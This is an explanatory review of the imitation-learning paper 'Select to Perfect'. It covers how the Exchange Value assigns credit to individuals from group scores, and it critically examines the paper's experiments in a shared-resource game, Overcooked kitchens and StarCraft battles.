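# "Select to Perfect": choosing whom to imitate in multi-agent data

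## The problem of mixed-quality group data, and the Exchange Value

Imitation learning trains an AI system on demonstrations, which are records of the situations others faced while doing a task and what they did in each one. From these, the system learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers use imitation learning when people can do a task well but cannot easily write down what doing it well involves. Driving is the usual example.

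The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning (BC), which treats the task as ordinary prediction. For each situation, the network outputs a probability for every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took. BC does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. If nine drivers in ten brake at an amber light and the tenth speeds up, a network that fits the records well will give speeding up a probability of about one in ten. More data of the same kind only makes that estimate more accurate.

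Large datasets of human behaviour are nearly always of mixed quality. Lei, Lee and colleagues observe in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* that records of multi-player games typically contain many different strategies, so a learner needs some protection against picking up the undesirable ones. The obvious protection is to remove the bad demonstrators first, which requires a judgement on each person, but often the only judgement on record is of the group. For example, a traffic camera gives a count of incidents at a junction, and a league table gives results for teams.

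*Select to Perfect*, by Tim Franzmeyer, Edith Elkind, Philip Torr, Jakob Foerster and João Henriques of Oxford, proposes a way to use such group scores to choose which individuals to imitate. It appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The same five researchers presented an earlier version, *Who to imitate*, at a 2023 workshop at ICML, another major conference in the field.

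The data consist of trajectories, each of which records the situations that arose in one episode and the actions of every agent in the group. A desired value function (DVF) gives each trajectory a number for how desirable it was, such as minus the number of collisions. Whoever trains the system chooses the DVF, and it need not match the demonstrators' goals; for example, the trainer may care about collisions when the drivers mostly wanted to reach their destinations.

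### Dividing a group's score among its members

Working out how much each member contributed to a group's result goes by the name of credit assignment. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds, has had a standard answer since Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the score of a group $S$. Let the players enter an empty room one at a time, and note how much the score changes as each comes in. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of entry:

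$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what player $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a carpenter makes 2 tables a day alone, her colleague makes 1, and together they make 5. If she comes in first, she adds 2 and he adds 3. If he comes in first, he adds 1 and she adds 4. Her Shapley value is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3, and his is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. The two values add up to the 5 tables they make together.

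As *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) notes, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the group's score. A member who never adds anything gets nothing. Two members who contribute identically get equal shares. If two games are combined by adding their scores, each member's shares add too. The formula is respected largely because of this result.

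The Shapley value is hard to apply to group records because each bracket in its formula is the difference between a group's score and the score of the same group with one more member. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the example of football. A team fields eleven players, so a league's records contain no score for the ten who would have played without the striker, and none for twelve. Whichever player one picks, at least one of the two scores in every bracket is missing. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* makes the general point that the formula is undefined when some of the groups in it cannot form.

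### Swapping a member in

When group size is fixed, an agent can join a group only by replacing one of its members. Agent $i$'s Exchange Value (EV) is the expected change in a group's score when $i$ replaces a random member of a random group that does not include $i$.

There is a simpler way to compute it. The group before the swap is a random group without $i$, and the group after the swap is, just as randomly, one of the groups with $i$. So for groups of size $m$ the Exchange Value is the average score of the groups with the agent minus the average score of the groups without:

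$$EV_i=\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}\sum_{\substack{|G|=m\\ i\in G}}v(G)\;-\;\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{m}}\sum_{\substack{|G|=m\\ i\notin G}}v(G)$$

Each of the two binomial coefficients is the number of groups in its sum. If a group appears in several trajectories, $v(G)$ is its average score over them.

Suppose that a camera has filmed four drivers, A, B, C and D, in every possible pair, and that the DVF is minus the number of incidents. The scores are AB 0, AC −1, AD −3, BC −1, BD −3 and CD −4. No film shows a driver alone, so the Shapley value is unavailable. The Exchange Values take a line of arithmetic each:

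| Driver | Average of pairs with the driver | Average of pairs without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4/3 | −8/3 | 4/3 |
| B | −4/3 | −8/3 | 4/3 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | −10/3 | −2/3 | −8/3 |

The values sum to zero. No single pair that includes D shows which of the two drivers was at fault, but comparing the pairs identifies D as the dangerous one.

A trainer who filters this table by group might keep the best three pairs, AB, AC and BC, and clone everyone in them. That gives six individual driving records, two each from A, B and C, even though C's pairs scored well because of A and B. This filter also discards the records of A and B driving beside D, which are the only evidence of how a careful driver copes with a reckless one. A trainer who instead keeps every agent with an Exchange Value above zero also gets six records, but three are from A and three from B, including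 the two beside D.

Every pair occurs in the example, but real records rarely include every possible group. A squad of 25 can field 4,457,400 different elevens, and a season has only a few dozen matches. With so many combinations missing, an agent that happened to play mostly with good partners will look better than it should. If a dataset gives people a new identifier in each episode, each identifier appears only once, so there is nothing to average. For such cases, the paper adds an estimation method, EV-Clustering, which clusters agents and values each cluster as a single agent.

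### How the Exchange Value relates to the Shapley value

When groups of every size do have scores, one can compute the difference between "with" and "without" at each size from 1 to $n-1$ and average the results. This gives the general form of the Exchange Value, and Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that it is the Shapley value with the zero moved and the scale changed:

$$EV_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\varphi_i-\frac{v(N)}{n}\right)$$

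Here $v(N)/n$ is an equal share of the full group's score. The Exchange Value subtracts this same number from every agent's Shapley value and multiplies the result by a positive constant, so both measures rank the agents identically. Shapley values add up to $v(N)$, so Exchange Values add up to zero.

A member who never adds anything has a Shapley value of 0 and therefore an Exchange Value of $-v(N)/(n-1)$, which is negative whenever the full group's score is positive. If the DVF counts tables made, this member scores below zero, because almost anyone else in that place would have made some. If the DVF instead counts incidents with a minus sign, $v(N)$ is negative and the same member scores above zero. Both results make sense if we read the Exchange Value as a comparison with a replacement.

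The driver example shows this too. Suppose that incidents add up, with none per trip due to A or B, one due to C and three due to D. These figures reproduce all six pair scores and also give scores for lone drivers, trios and all four together, who score −4. Each driver's Shapley value is then minus the number of incidents that driver causes per trip: 0, 0, −1 and −3. Subtracting an equal share of the −4, which is −1, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 4/3, 4/3, 0 and −8/3, as in the table.

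That match depends on the incidents being additive. A driver who manages well with one other car around and badly with two would have different Exchange Values in pairs and trios, and the formula would hold only for the average over all group sizes. Every experiment in *Select to Perfect* uses groups of a fixed size. The Shapley value is undefined in that setting, so the theorem does not apply, and Shapley's four conditions cannot be used to justify the experiments' scores.

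How new is the comparison itself? Cooperative game theory had it, or something one step away from it, decades earlier. Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, prove a formula that they credit to a 1992 paper of Dragan's:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{h=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h}\left(\bar v_h-\bar v_h^{\,i}\right)$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the average score of all groups of size $h$, and $\bar v_h^{\,i}$ is the average score of those without player $i$, with $\bar v_n^{\,i}$ set to zero because every group of size $n$ contains $i$. A share $h/n of the groups of size $h$ contain $i$, so the average over all of them exceeds the average without $i$ by $h/n$ times the gap between the averages with and without $i$. The $h$ cancels against the $1/h$ in front, and the term for the full group becomes $v(N)/n$. The result is the relation between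 the Shapley value and the Exchange Value, with the terms in a different order.

Rothblum's chapter *Combinatorial representations of the Shapley value based on average relative payoffs* (2009) takes the same approach. It obtains a player's Shapley value by averaging the payoffs of the groups that contain the player, measured relative to a base level, first within each group size and then across sizes. It derives three versions, each with a different base level.

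Game theorists have also studied the fixed-size case. In *Rankings and values for team games*, Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez (2010) consider games in which only groups of one given size can have a nonzero score, with company teams and sports leagues in mind. They show that such games allow essentially one ranking of the players. Suppose a player's rating is a weighted sum of the group scores, and the rule treats all players alike. Then the weight on a group can depend only on whether the player belongs to it, so the rating is a multiple of the total score of the player's own groups, plus a constant that is the same for every player. Any two such rules therefore rank the players in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The Exchange Value is a rule of this kind, so with complete data it ranks agents by the average score of the groups they were in.

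Filling the missing sizes with zeros also makes the Shapley formula computable. For the four drivers it gives 1/3, 1/3, 0 and −2/3, a quarter of each driver's Exchange Value, and in general it gives the fixed-size Exchange Value divided by $n$. The claim that the Shapley value fails on football is therefore correct by definition, but this simple convention fixes the problem and gives the same values up to scale. The zeros are only placeholders. Among the drivers, where all real scores are zero or below, using them means treating every trio as if it had driven perfectly.

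The arithmetic is therefore older than the paper. Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to decide whom to imitate, and they provide a way to estimate the result from records in which most of the groups are missing.

### From values to a trained policy

The training method, EV2BC, is behaviour cloning with a gate in front. The trainer computes or estimates an Exchange Value for every agent, fixes a threshold $c$, and minimises

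$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i\in N}\mathbf 1[EV_i>c]\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

$D_i$ holds the pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$ from agent $i$'s records, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that action. The second sum is the ordinary cloning loss, which falls as the network better predicts agent $i$'s actions. The term in bold is 1 if the agent's value exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so training excludes agents at or below the threshold. Because this selects whole agents rather than individual actions, the training set includes a chosen driver's occasional lapses and omits an excluded driver's good driving.

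Raising the threshold $c$ leaves fewer but better demonstrators. In the four-driver example, a threshold of 0 keeps six of the twelve individual records, a threshold of −1 keeps nine by including driver C, and a threshold of 4/3 keeps none. A small set of excellent demonstrations can still produce a poor policy, because it may not cover the situations the cloned agent drifts into. If $c$ is below every agent's Exchange Value, EV2BC is the same as ordinary behaviour cloning.

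A threshold of zero compares each driver with the population's average, not with a fixed standard of conduct. Removing D from the population lowers C's value from 0 to −1, though C drives exactly as before. Placing C among three drivers like D instead raises C's value to 2, the highest of the four, and a trainer using a threshold of zero would then clone a driver who causes an incident on every trip. The method finds the better members of a dataset, but the trainer has to judge from the scores themselves whether those members are good enough.

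Franzmeyer and colleagues compare EV2BC with three other ways of using the same data. One, BC on all the records, shows what happens without selection. Another, Group-BC, keeps the high-scoring trajectories and clones every agent in them, like the filter that kept C. Group-BC is the most informative comparison because it uses the same scores and cloning procedure as EV2BC and differs only in selecting groups rather than individuals.

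The remaining baseline, OMAR, uses offline multi-agent reinforcement learning rather than imitation in this sense. It searches a fixed set of records for actions that lead to high reward, without trying anything out in the environment. In these comparisons, its only reward is the DVF score at the end of each trajectory. It must therefore work out both which agent earned the score and which of that agent's many actions were responsible, while EV2BC needs only one number per agent. Outperforming OMAR under these conditions is weaker evidence for the Exchange Value than outperforming Group-BC, because OMAR may fail simply because it receives no reward earlier in the trajectory.

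## Tests with agents of known quality: a shared resource and a simulated kitchen

An Exchange Value can't be checked when the demonstrators are people, because nobody knows how much each one really contributed. *Select to Perfect* also tests programmed agents, whose contributions the experimenter knows in advance, in two environments: a shared resource that agents can overuse and a two-player cooking game. Each agent keeps its identity from one episode to the next.

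### The shared resource

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people who share a resource each gain by taking more of it, and together they ruin it. In the simulated version, a pool starts at 200 units and grows by 25% a step for 50 steps while the agents draw from it. Each agent follows one of four kinds of consumption rule. The smaller experiment has 12 agents playing in groups of three, and the larger has 120 playing in groups of ten.

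Franzmeyer and colleagues use three desired value functions: the final size of the pool, the group's total consumption, and the consumption of the agent that got least. These can reward different conduct, since a group that never takes anything does best on the first and scores zero on the other two. But with growth this fast, waiting to consume raises the score on all three. A unit left in the pool for 49 steps becomes about 56,000 units, so even a group that wants to consume as much as possible should wait and empty the pool at the last step.

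With 12 agents, behaviour cloning on all the records gave a final pool of 2,694 units. Group-BC, which selects good groups to imitate, roughly doubled that to 5,324, and EV2BC, which selects good individuals, roughly doubled it again to 10,577.

EV2BC imitated only the agents above the 90th percentile of Exchange Value, which with 12 agents means one or two. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the ranking puts a good consumption rule at the top, which is easy to achieve here. Twelve agents form 220 trios, and each agent belongs to 55 of them. If the others take a fixed amount or a fixed share of the pool, swapping in an agent who takes less leaves a larger pool whoever the companions are. Averaging over many trios will then identify the restrained agents. An agent that adjusted its consumption to what its companions took would be harder to rate.

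Every trio contains three different agents, so however strictly a trainer filters the trios for Group-BC, the best agent supplies at most a third of the individual records that remain. In groups of ten, the limit is a tenth. Selecting individuals avoids this limit, and that advantage should grow with the size of the group. The values are also harder to obtain in the larger experiment, where 120 agents can form about 116 trillion different groups of ten.

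The reported pool sizes are hard to reconcile with the growth rule. An untouched pool would reach $200\times1.25^{50}$, or about 14 million units, and EV2BC's result is less than a thousandth of that. Suppose first that a group takes a fixed amount each step. The pool first grows by 50 units, so taking exactly 50 after each step's growth keeps it at 200. Taking 49 leaves about 280,000 at the end, and taking 51 empties the pool at the eighteenth step. Fixed amounts would therefore give a final pool of a few thousand only by a remarkable coincidence, or as an average over groups that mostly ended with nothing.

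Fixed shares fit the results better. A group that takes 13.4% of the pool after each step's growth ends with 10,577 units, the same as EV2BC, and the results for Group-BC and BC correspond to shares of 14.6% and 15.7%. If the groups did take fixed shares, even the policy cloned from the most restrained agents consumed more than half of the pool's growth. A ceiling on the pool would also produce small numbers, but the stated rule of 25% growth doesn't include one, and that rule alone does not explain the results.

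The size of the gaps therefore means little, and the order of the three methods is the more solid finding. If the groups did take fixed shares, a difference of just over two percentage points in what they took at each step compounded into a fourfold difference in the final pool.

### The simulated kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the cooking game, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, to study how AI systems cooperate with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team a reward of 20, and a standard episode lasts 400 steps.

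*Select to Perfect* uses two of the kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks work in a confined space and easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they must travel between opposite corners of the kitchen, and they get in each other's way unless they agree on who goes in which direction.

A planning algorithm controls the 100 simulated cooks, and each cook has a trait λ between −1 and 1. A cook with λ = 1 plays nearly optimally, and one with λ = −1 works against its partner. One dataset spreads the traits evenly over this range. In the other, 25 of the cooks are adversaries, so 2,175 of the 4,950 possible pairs (44%) include at least one.

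The method uses only the pairs' scores, so its results can be checked against each agent's known quality, the trait. Exchange Values rise with λ, as they should.

How much this proves depends on how the cooks affect each other. If each cook simply added a fixed amount to the pair's score, a cook's Exchange Value would be that amount minus the average amount of the other cooks, and the link to λ would be almost guaranteed. In the kitchen, though, one cook can reduce the pair's score to zero by standing in a doorway. Suppose, at the other extreme, that any pair with an adversary scores zero and every other pair scores 100. In the dataset with 25 adversaries, an honest cook's Exchange Value is then about +19 and an adversary's about −57. The averages still separate the two kinds clearly because every honest cook loses the same share of its episodes, a quarter, to bad partners.

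The trait is an imperfect measure of what a cook contributes. Carroll and colleagues describe a near-optimal planner for the game. It computes the best joint plan for both cooks, assuming that the partner will also play optimally, then takes one step and plans again based on what the partner did. Two such planners did very well together, but a planner paired with a model of human play did far worse, largely because people move more slowly than the planner assumes. If the simulated cooks plan in the same way, a cook with a trait of 1 is excellent beside another such cook but may be much less useful beside a poor one. An Exchange Value averages over the partners in the dataset, so it measures how useful a cook is in that population.

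### The scores, and their unit

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the score in this game the number of soups. It cannot be that. A soup cooks for 20 steps, so one pot yields at most 20 soups in an episode of 400 steps, and the best score in Cramped Room with evenly spread traits is 91.6. A kitchen would need five pots in constant use to produce so many. The figures make sense as the game's reward, at 20 points a soup. In that setting, the four methods compare as follows:

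| Method | Average score | Soups per episode, at 20 points each |
|---|---|---|
| OMAR | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| BC | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Group-BC | 54.2 | 2.7 |
| EV2BC | 91.6 | 4.6 |

The methods rank the same in either unit, but the conversion shows how well the trained cooks play. Carroll and colleagues provide a rough benchmark. When cleaning their human data, they discarded pairs who earned less than one person could have earned alone, which they put at about 220 points in Cramped Room and 150 in Coordination Ring over some 1,200 steps. That is about 73 and 50 points per 400 steps. In Cramped Room, the EV2BC policy therefore earned about a quarter more than one competent person working alone, and the Group-BC policy earned less than that person.

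The gap between EV2BC and Group-BC is large here, as one would expect when traits are evenly spread. Many cooks are mediocre, and one of them can pass Group-BC's filter thanks to a strong partner, as driver C did thanks to A and B.

OMAR, the offline reinforcement learning method, did worse even than cloning everyone. Its design accounts for much of this. As Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, OMAR trains a network called a critic to estimate how much reward will follow from each action. The target for that estimate is

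$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(o',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward at the current step, $\bar Q(o',a')$ is the critic's own estimate for the next observation and action, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. (In practice OMAR keeps two such estimates and uses the lower.) The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. To help it, OMAR samples a set of candidate actions, has the critic rate them, and pulls the policy towards the best.

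When the only reward comes at the end of a 400-step episode, $r$ is zero at the other 399 steps. The critic can learn about an early action only by passing the final score back through hundreds of its own estimates, each with some error. Discounting also shrinks the score. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, less than 2% of it reaches the first step. The critic then rates all early actions about the same, so picking the best of the sampled candidates amounts to picking one at random.

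Sparse rewards make learning difficult even for methods that train by playing the game. Carroll and colleagues, who trained agents by live reinforcement learning, gave 20 points for every soup. They added small rewards for putting an onion in the pot, fetching a dish while a soup cooked and picking up the soup, and phased these out during training. In *Select to Perfect*, OMAR was trained without such added rewards and without playing the game. Pan and colleagues report strong results for OMAR on tasks with intermediate rewards.

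### The exception in Coordination Ring

Franzmeyer and colleagues write that EV2BC "clearly outperforms" the baselines, which is a fair description of the results in Cramped Room but not of all the results. In Coordination Ring, on the dataset with adversaries, Group-BC scored 14.6 ± 2.5 and EV2BC scored 12.4 ± 2.7, where ± gives the standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds. The difference of 2.2 points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to establish that Group-BC is better, but the result doesn't support the claim that EV2BC is better.

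Both scores are also very low, at 0.7 and 0.6 soups per episode; one person working alone would serve about 2.5. Neither method produced a policy that can reliably finish a soup, so the comparison is weak evidence about which one chose the better demonstrators.

The kind of data may explain part of the tie. In the extreme case above, where an adversary ruins every pair it joins, the pairs that score well contain no adversaries. Filtering by group therefore removes every adversary, and individual values add nothing. Such adversaries are easier for Group-BC to handle than a population full of mediocre cooks. This cannot be the whole explanation, since EV2BC came out ahead with adversaries in Cramped Room.

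The ring itself probably matters too. Two cooks who meet head-on in a narrow passage make no progress until one gives way, and cloned policies are bad at giving way. Carroll and colleagues found that their cloned models of human players sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other. They added a rule that made a model act at random after three steps in the same place. Their planning agents, which chose actions deterministically, often got stuck in loops until the episode ended.

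EV2BC may be more exposed to this problem than Group-BC because it keeps all the records of a chosen cook. With 25 adversaries among 100 cooks, about a quarter of an honest cook's possible partners are adversaries. If the honest cook spends much of those episodes blocked in a corridor, its clone learns from long stretches of pushing against an obstacle. Group-BC discards most such episodes because they score badly. Keeping records of good agents working with bad ones was an advantage in the driver example, but it helps only if the good agent coped with the bad one. A trainer could test this by taking the cooks that EV2BC selects and cloning them only from their higher-scoring episodes.

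## Tests with anonymous agents: human cooks and StarCraft teams

The simulated cooks kept their identities across episodes, so each cook's scores with many different partners could be compared. Data about people often lack these lasting identities. In fully anonymised data, each person has a new identifier in every episode, so each agent has only one score, which it shares with its teammates.

### What a single appearance reveals

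Suppose the camera had filmed the four drivers in only two pairs, AB with a score of 0 and CD with a score of −4. The average with A is 0 and the average without A is −4, so A's estimated Exchange Value is 4, and so is B's. C and D both get −4, although D causes three times as many incidents as C. The estimates can't distinguish two people who always appear together, however often the camera films them.

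If a dataset has $M$ trajectories and every agent appears in only one of them, the estimate for agent $i$ in group $G$ works out as

$$EV_i=\frac{M}{M-1}\bigl(v(G)-\bar v\bigr)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average score of all $M$ trajectories. This is the team's own score, shifted and stretched, and it is the same for everyone in the team. Keeping the agents above some Exchange Value then means keeping the teams above some score, which is what Group-BC does. Without further information, EV2BC and its main rival become the same method.

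Most datasets lie between this case and one in which every group occurs. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the error in the estimated values grows as fewer groups are observed. This is because luck in the draw of partners has less chance to average out. If contributions add up and partners are random, a cook's average score over $k$ games includes the average contribution of $k$ partners, and the error from that luck shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. After one game, this error is as large as the typical difference between cooks, and after 50 games it is at most a seventh of that. The error is larger in bigger teams, because in a team of five only a fifth of the variance in the score comes from any one member.

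### EV-Clustering, step by step

The paper handles missing groups by pooling agents. EV-Clustering assigns every agent to one of a few clusters and treats the members of a cluster as one agent who played all of their games. It then computes one Exchange Value per cluster and gives it to every member. For example, ten cooks with five games each are treated as one cook with fifty games, which averages out much of the luck in which partners they had.

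This helps only if the members of a cluster are alike, and the trainer does not know in advance which agents are alike. EV-Clustering therefore compares possible assignments of agents to clusters and chooses the one in which Exchange Values vary most across agents. If every cluster has the same mix of good and bad cooks, the clusters have about the same average and the variance is close to zero, but it rises when good and bad cooks are put in separate clusters.

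That reasoning becomes exact when contributions simply add up. Let each agent have a hidden contribution $\theta_i$, and let a group's score be the sum of its members' contributions. With complete data, as with the four drivers, an agent's Exchange Value is then its contribution minus the average contribution $\bar\theta$, multiplied by a constant. If a cluster's value is the average of its members' values, the variance of the Exchange Values depends only on how far the cluster averages $\bar\theta_k$ lie from $\bar\theta$. The total spread of the contributions splits into two parts:

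$$\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2=\sum_k n_k(\bar\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2+\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(\theta_i-\bar\theta_k)^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of agents in cluster $k$. The left side does not depend on the clusters, so maximising the spread between clusters minimises the spread within them, which is the aim of k-means, a standard clustering method. In the additive case, EV-Clustering is therefore one-dimensional k-means on contributions that nobody has observed directly.

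The four drivers contribute 0, 0, −1 and −3. With two clusters, the best split groups A, B and C and leaves D alone. Its within-cluster spread is 2/3, compared with 2 for grouping A with B and C with D. The cluster of A, B and C gets an Exchange Value of 8/9, and D gets −8/3. A trainer with a threshold of zero would clone C along with A and B, though C's own Exchange Value is only 0. Using more clusters would reduce this effect of pooling, but each cluster's average would be based on fewer games.

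Maximising variance also works less well when data are scarce, because an agent who happened to have good partners looks like a good agent, and clustering these lucky agents together increases the variance too. In the extreme case of fully anonymised data, the clusters furthest apart are the members of high-scoring teams and the members of low-scoring teams, so the method sorts teams and again reproduces Group-BC. A pair with a middling score may well consist of one good cook and one bad one, but the scores can't be used to tell which is which, because they would be the same with the two labels swapped.

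### Using behaviour to link the episodes

A trainer can tell two teammates apart by the records of what each did, though not by the scores. If a cook in one game acts much like a cook in another, the trainer can put them in the same cluster without knowing whether they are the same person. The cluster then appears in many games with different partners, so the trainer can again compare scores from games with and without it.

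For Overcooked, Franzmeyer and colleagues take the 200 most common situations in the data and record how often each agent chose each action in them. They compress these frequencies into a short description of each agent using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the data vary most, and cluster the descriptions into three groups. EV-Clustering then searches for the assignment with the greatest variance in Exchange Value, with a small penalty for moving agents out of their behavioural cluster.

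If that penalty is too weak, the search can go back to sorting agents by their teams' scores. If it is very strong, behaviour alone determines the three clusters, and the scores are used only to rank them.

Behaviour is also an indirect guide to contribution. Two cooks may act differently and be equally useful, or act almost identically except that one has a habit that ruins the soup. A description based on the 200 most common situations is likely to miss a fault that shows up only in rare ones, and in driving, the rare situations cause the accidents. More recent methods learn the description of an agent instead of building it by hand. Lei and colleagues, who learn a representation of each demonstrator's strategy from the trajectories, note that existing methods often need to know which player is which. Other methods select whole episodes. *MisoDICE* (2025), a method for multi-agent demonstrations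 of unlabelled and mixed quality, begins by labelling entire trajectories, so it does not divide credit within a team.

To check the clusters, *Select to Perfect* uses the simulated cooks, whose trait λ is known. With half the data observed, clustering reduced the variance of λ within clusters by about 89%. If traits are spread evenly and there are three clusters, this matches a perfect sort into three equal bands, which would remove eight ninths of the variance.

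But even half the data is enough here, because each of the 100 cooks still appears with about 50 partners. The results were worst when each agent appeared only once, as in all the anonymous datasets. So the 89% accuracy shows that the method can sort agents well when they have dozens of partners, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on the human data.

### Human cooks

The human games come from Carroll and colleagues, who recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play in pairs. After they discarded short and low-scoring games, 16 remained for each of the two kitchens used here. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the unfiltered data, which makes sense for a method meant to handle bad demonstrators. Removing games with a low joint score is a mild form of Group-BC.

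The average scores and their standard deviations over five training runs were:

| Method | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 104.9 ± 12.4 |
| Group-BC | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 102.2 ± 6.2 |
| EV2BC | 170.9 ± 6.8 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |

At 20 points a soup, the EV2BC policy served about 8.5 soups per episode in Cramped Room and 5.7 in Coordination Ring. Both are more than twice the rough benchmark for one competent person working alone, so the cloned policies could cook, unlike those trained on the adversarial data in Coordination Ring. The methods differed much less than with simulated cooks. EV2BC beat Group-BC by 5% in Cramped Room and 12% in Coordination Ring, compared with 69% for the evenly spread simulated cooks in Cramped Room. The smaller gap is plausible because few people try to play badly, and cloning everyone already works fairly well.

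In Coordination Ring, EV2BC leads Group-BC by 12.7 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. With five runs per method, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7.6-point lead in Cramped Room is only 1.9 times its standard error, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. EV2BC's lead over plain BC is clear in Cramped Room but doubtful in Coordination Ring, where BC's scores varied a lot from run to run.

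These calculations, based on five runs with different seeds, estimate how much the result changes when a network is retrained on the same games, but not how much it would change with different players. Three clusters give six possible pairings, so the 16 cleaned games would provide fewer than three games per pairing on average, and the uncleaned data would not add many more. One unusually good or bad game could therefore change which cluster ranks highest. Collecting another set of games from new players would be more informative than training with another fifty seeds.

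The behavioural descriptions also rest on little data. Each person is described by the frequencies of six actions in each of 200 situations, or 1,200 numbers, but a person's game has only about 1,200 steps. Even if every step fell in one of those situations, each situation would have an average of six steps. PCA can find strong patterns in such sparse counts, such as a player standing still most of the time, but it would probably miss subtle differences in skill.

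People also adapt to their partners. Carroll and colleagues observed that human players learn during an episode to anticipate a partner's habits, for example by keeping out of the way of an AI cook that sticks to one route. A player's recorded behavior therefore depends partly on the partner, and two equally considerate cooks may end up in different clusters because one had a more inflexible partner.

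The test shows that cloning the people EV2BC selected gave higher scores, but it can't show that they were the better cooks, because nobody knows the participants' true contributions. Another possible explanation in Coordination Ring is that the selected people behaved more consistently. Two cooks can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise, and Carroll and colleagues report that people have no fixed preference. A policy cloned from a mixture of habits may turn one way at one moment and the other way at the next. Clones of a single behavioural cluster could do better because the demonstrations agree with each other, especially if the same policy controls both cooks. Cloning each of the three clusters separately would help to distinguish the two explanations. If consistency explains the higher scores, clones of the clusters with low Exchange Values should also beat BC.

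### StarCraft teams

The other anonymous dataset has more agents per team and no people. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is near it, and fights alongside its teammates against an army run by the game's built-in AI. Philip Torr and Jakob Foerster worked on both this benchmark and *Select to Perfect*.

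Franzmeyer and colleagues created 200 agents of varying skill by saving policies at the start of training, halfway through and at the end. They then sampled 100 groups out of roughly $10^9$ possible ones (some copies of the paper misprint this as "109"). The figure fits teams of five, since 200 agents can form about 2.5 billion such teams. With 500 places across the 100 teams, each agent would play 2.5 games on average, but the anonymous identifiers hide which appearances belong to the same agent.

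The method here describes behaviour by treating each agent's sequence of actions as a text and applying TF-IDF, a technique from document search. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document, and less weight the more other documents contain it. Applied to actions, it gives less weight to what every agent does and more to what distinguishes one agent from another. The method then clusters agents with similar weights and assigns each cluster an Exchange Value as before.

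This population should be fairly easy to sort, because a network saved before training acts more or less at random and its sequence of actions will look quite unlike a trained agent's. The benchmark's rules may also help, since Samvelyan and colleagues allow a dead unit only one action, which does nothing. The sequence for an agent that died early therefore ends in a long run of that action. Unless the clustering ignored that action, it had direct evidence of which agents survived. Early death often indicates poor play, although a unit may also die early because it drew the enemy's fire away from the others. Differences in caution between human drivers would be much harder to detect from their actions.

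*Select to Perfect* reports that its method, EV2BC, outperforms the baselines, but it mentions only at the end of an appendix that the StarCraft trajectories were first filtered by group score. In that test, EV2BC therefore selected both groups and individuals, so any lead over plain BC could come entirely from selecting groups. Only the comparison with Group-BC can isolate the effect of the Exchange Values, and only if both methods used the same filter.

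Filtering first can also distort the agents' values if the trainer estimates them from the remaining teams. Suppose half of all agents are good and contribute 1, the rest contribute 0, and teams are random pairs. Before filtering, a good agent's teams average 1.5 and a bad agent's 0.5. Discarding the pairs that scored 0 leaves the good agents' average at 1.5 but raises the bad agents' to 1, because the only bad agents left are those with a good partner. Good agents still rank higher in this example, but the gap has halved, and a smaller gap is harder to detect with noisy scores and 100 teams.

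The three maps test somewhat different things:

| Map | Team | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots |

On 2s3z, each team has Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range, so an agent's actions reveal its unit type as well as its skill. The Exchange Value assumes that any agent can take the place of any other, which is doubtful when the two types fight so differently. If the clusters followed unit type, they would be useless for assigning credit, because every team contains Stalkers and there would be no teams without the Stalker cluster for comparison.

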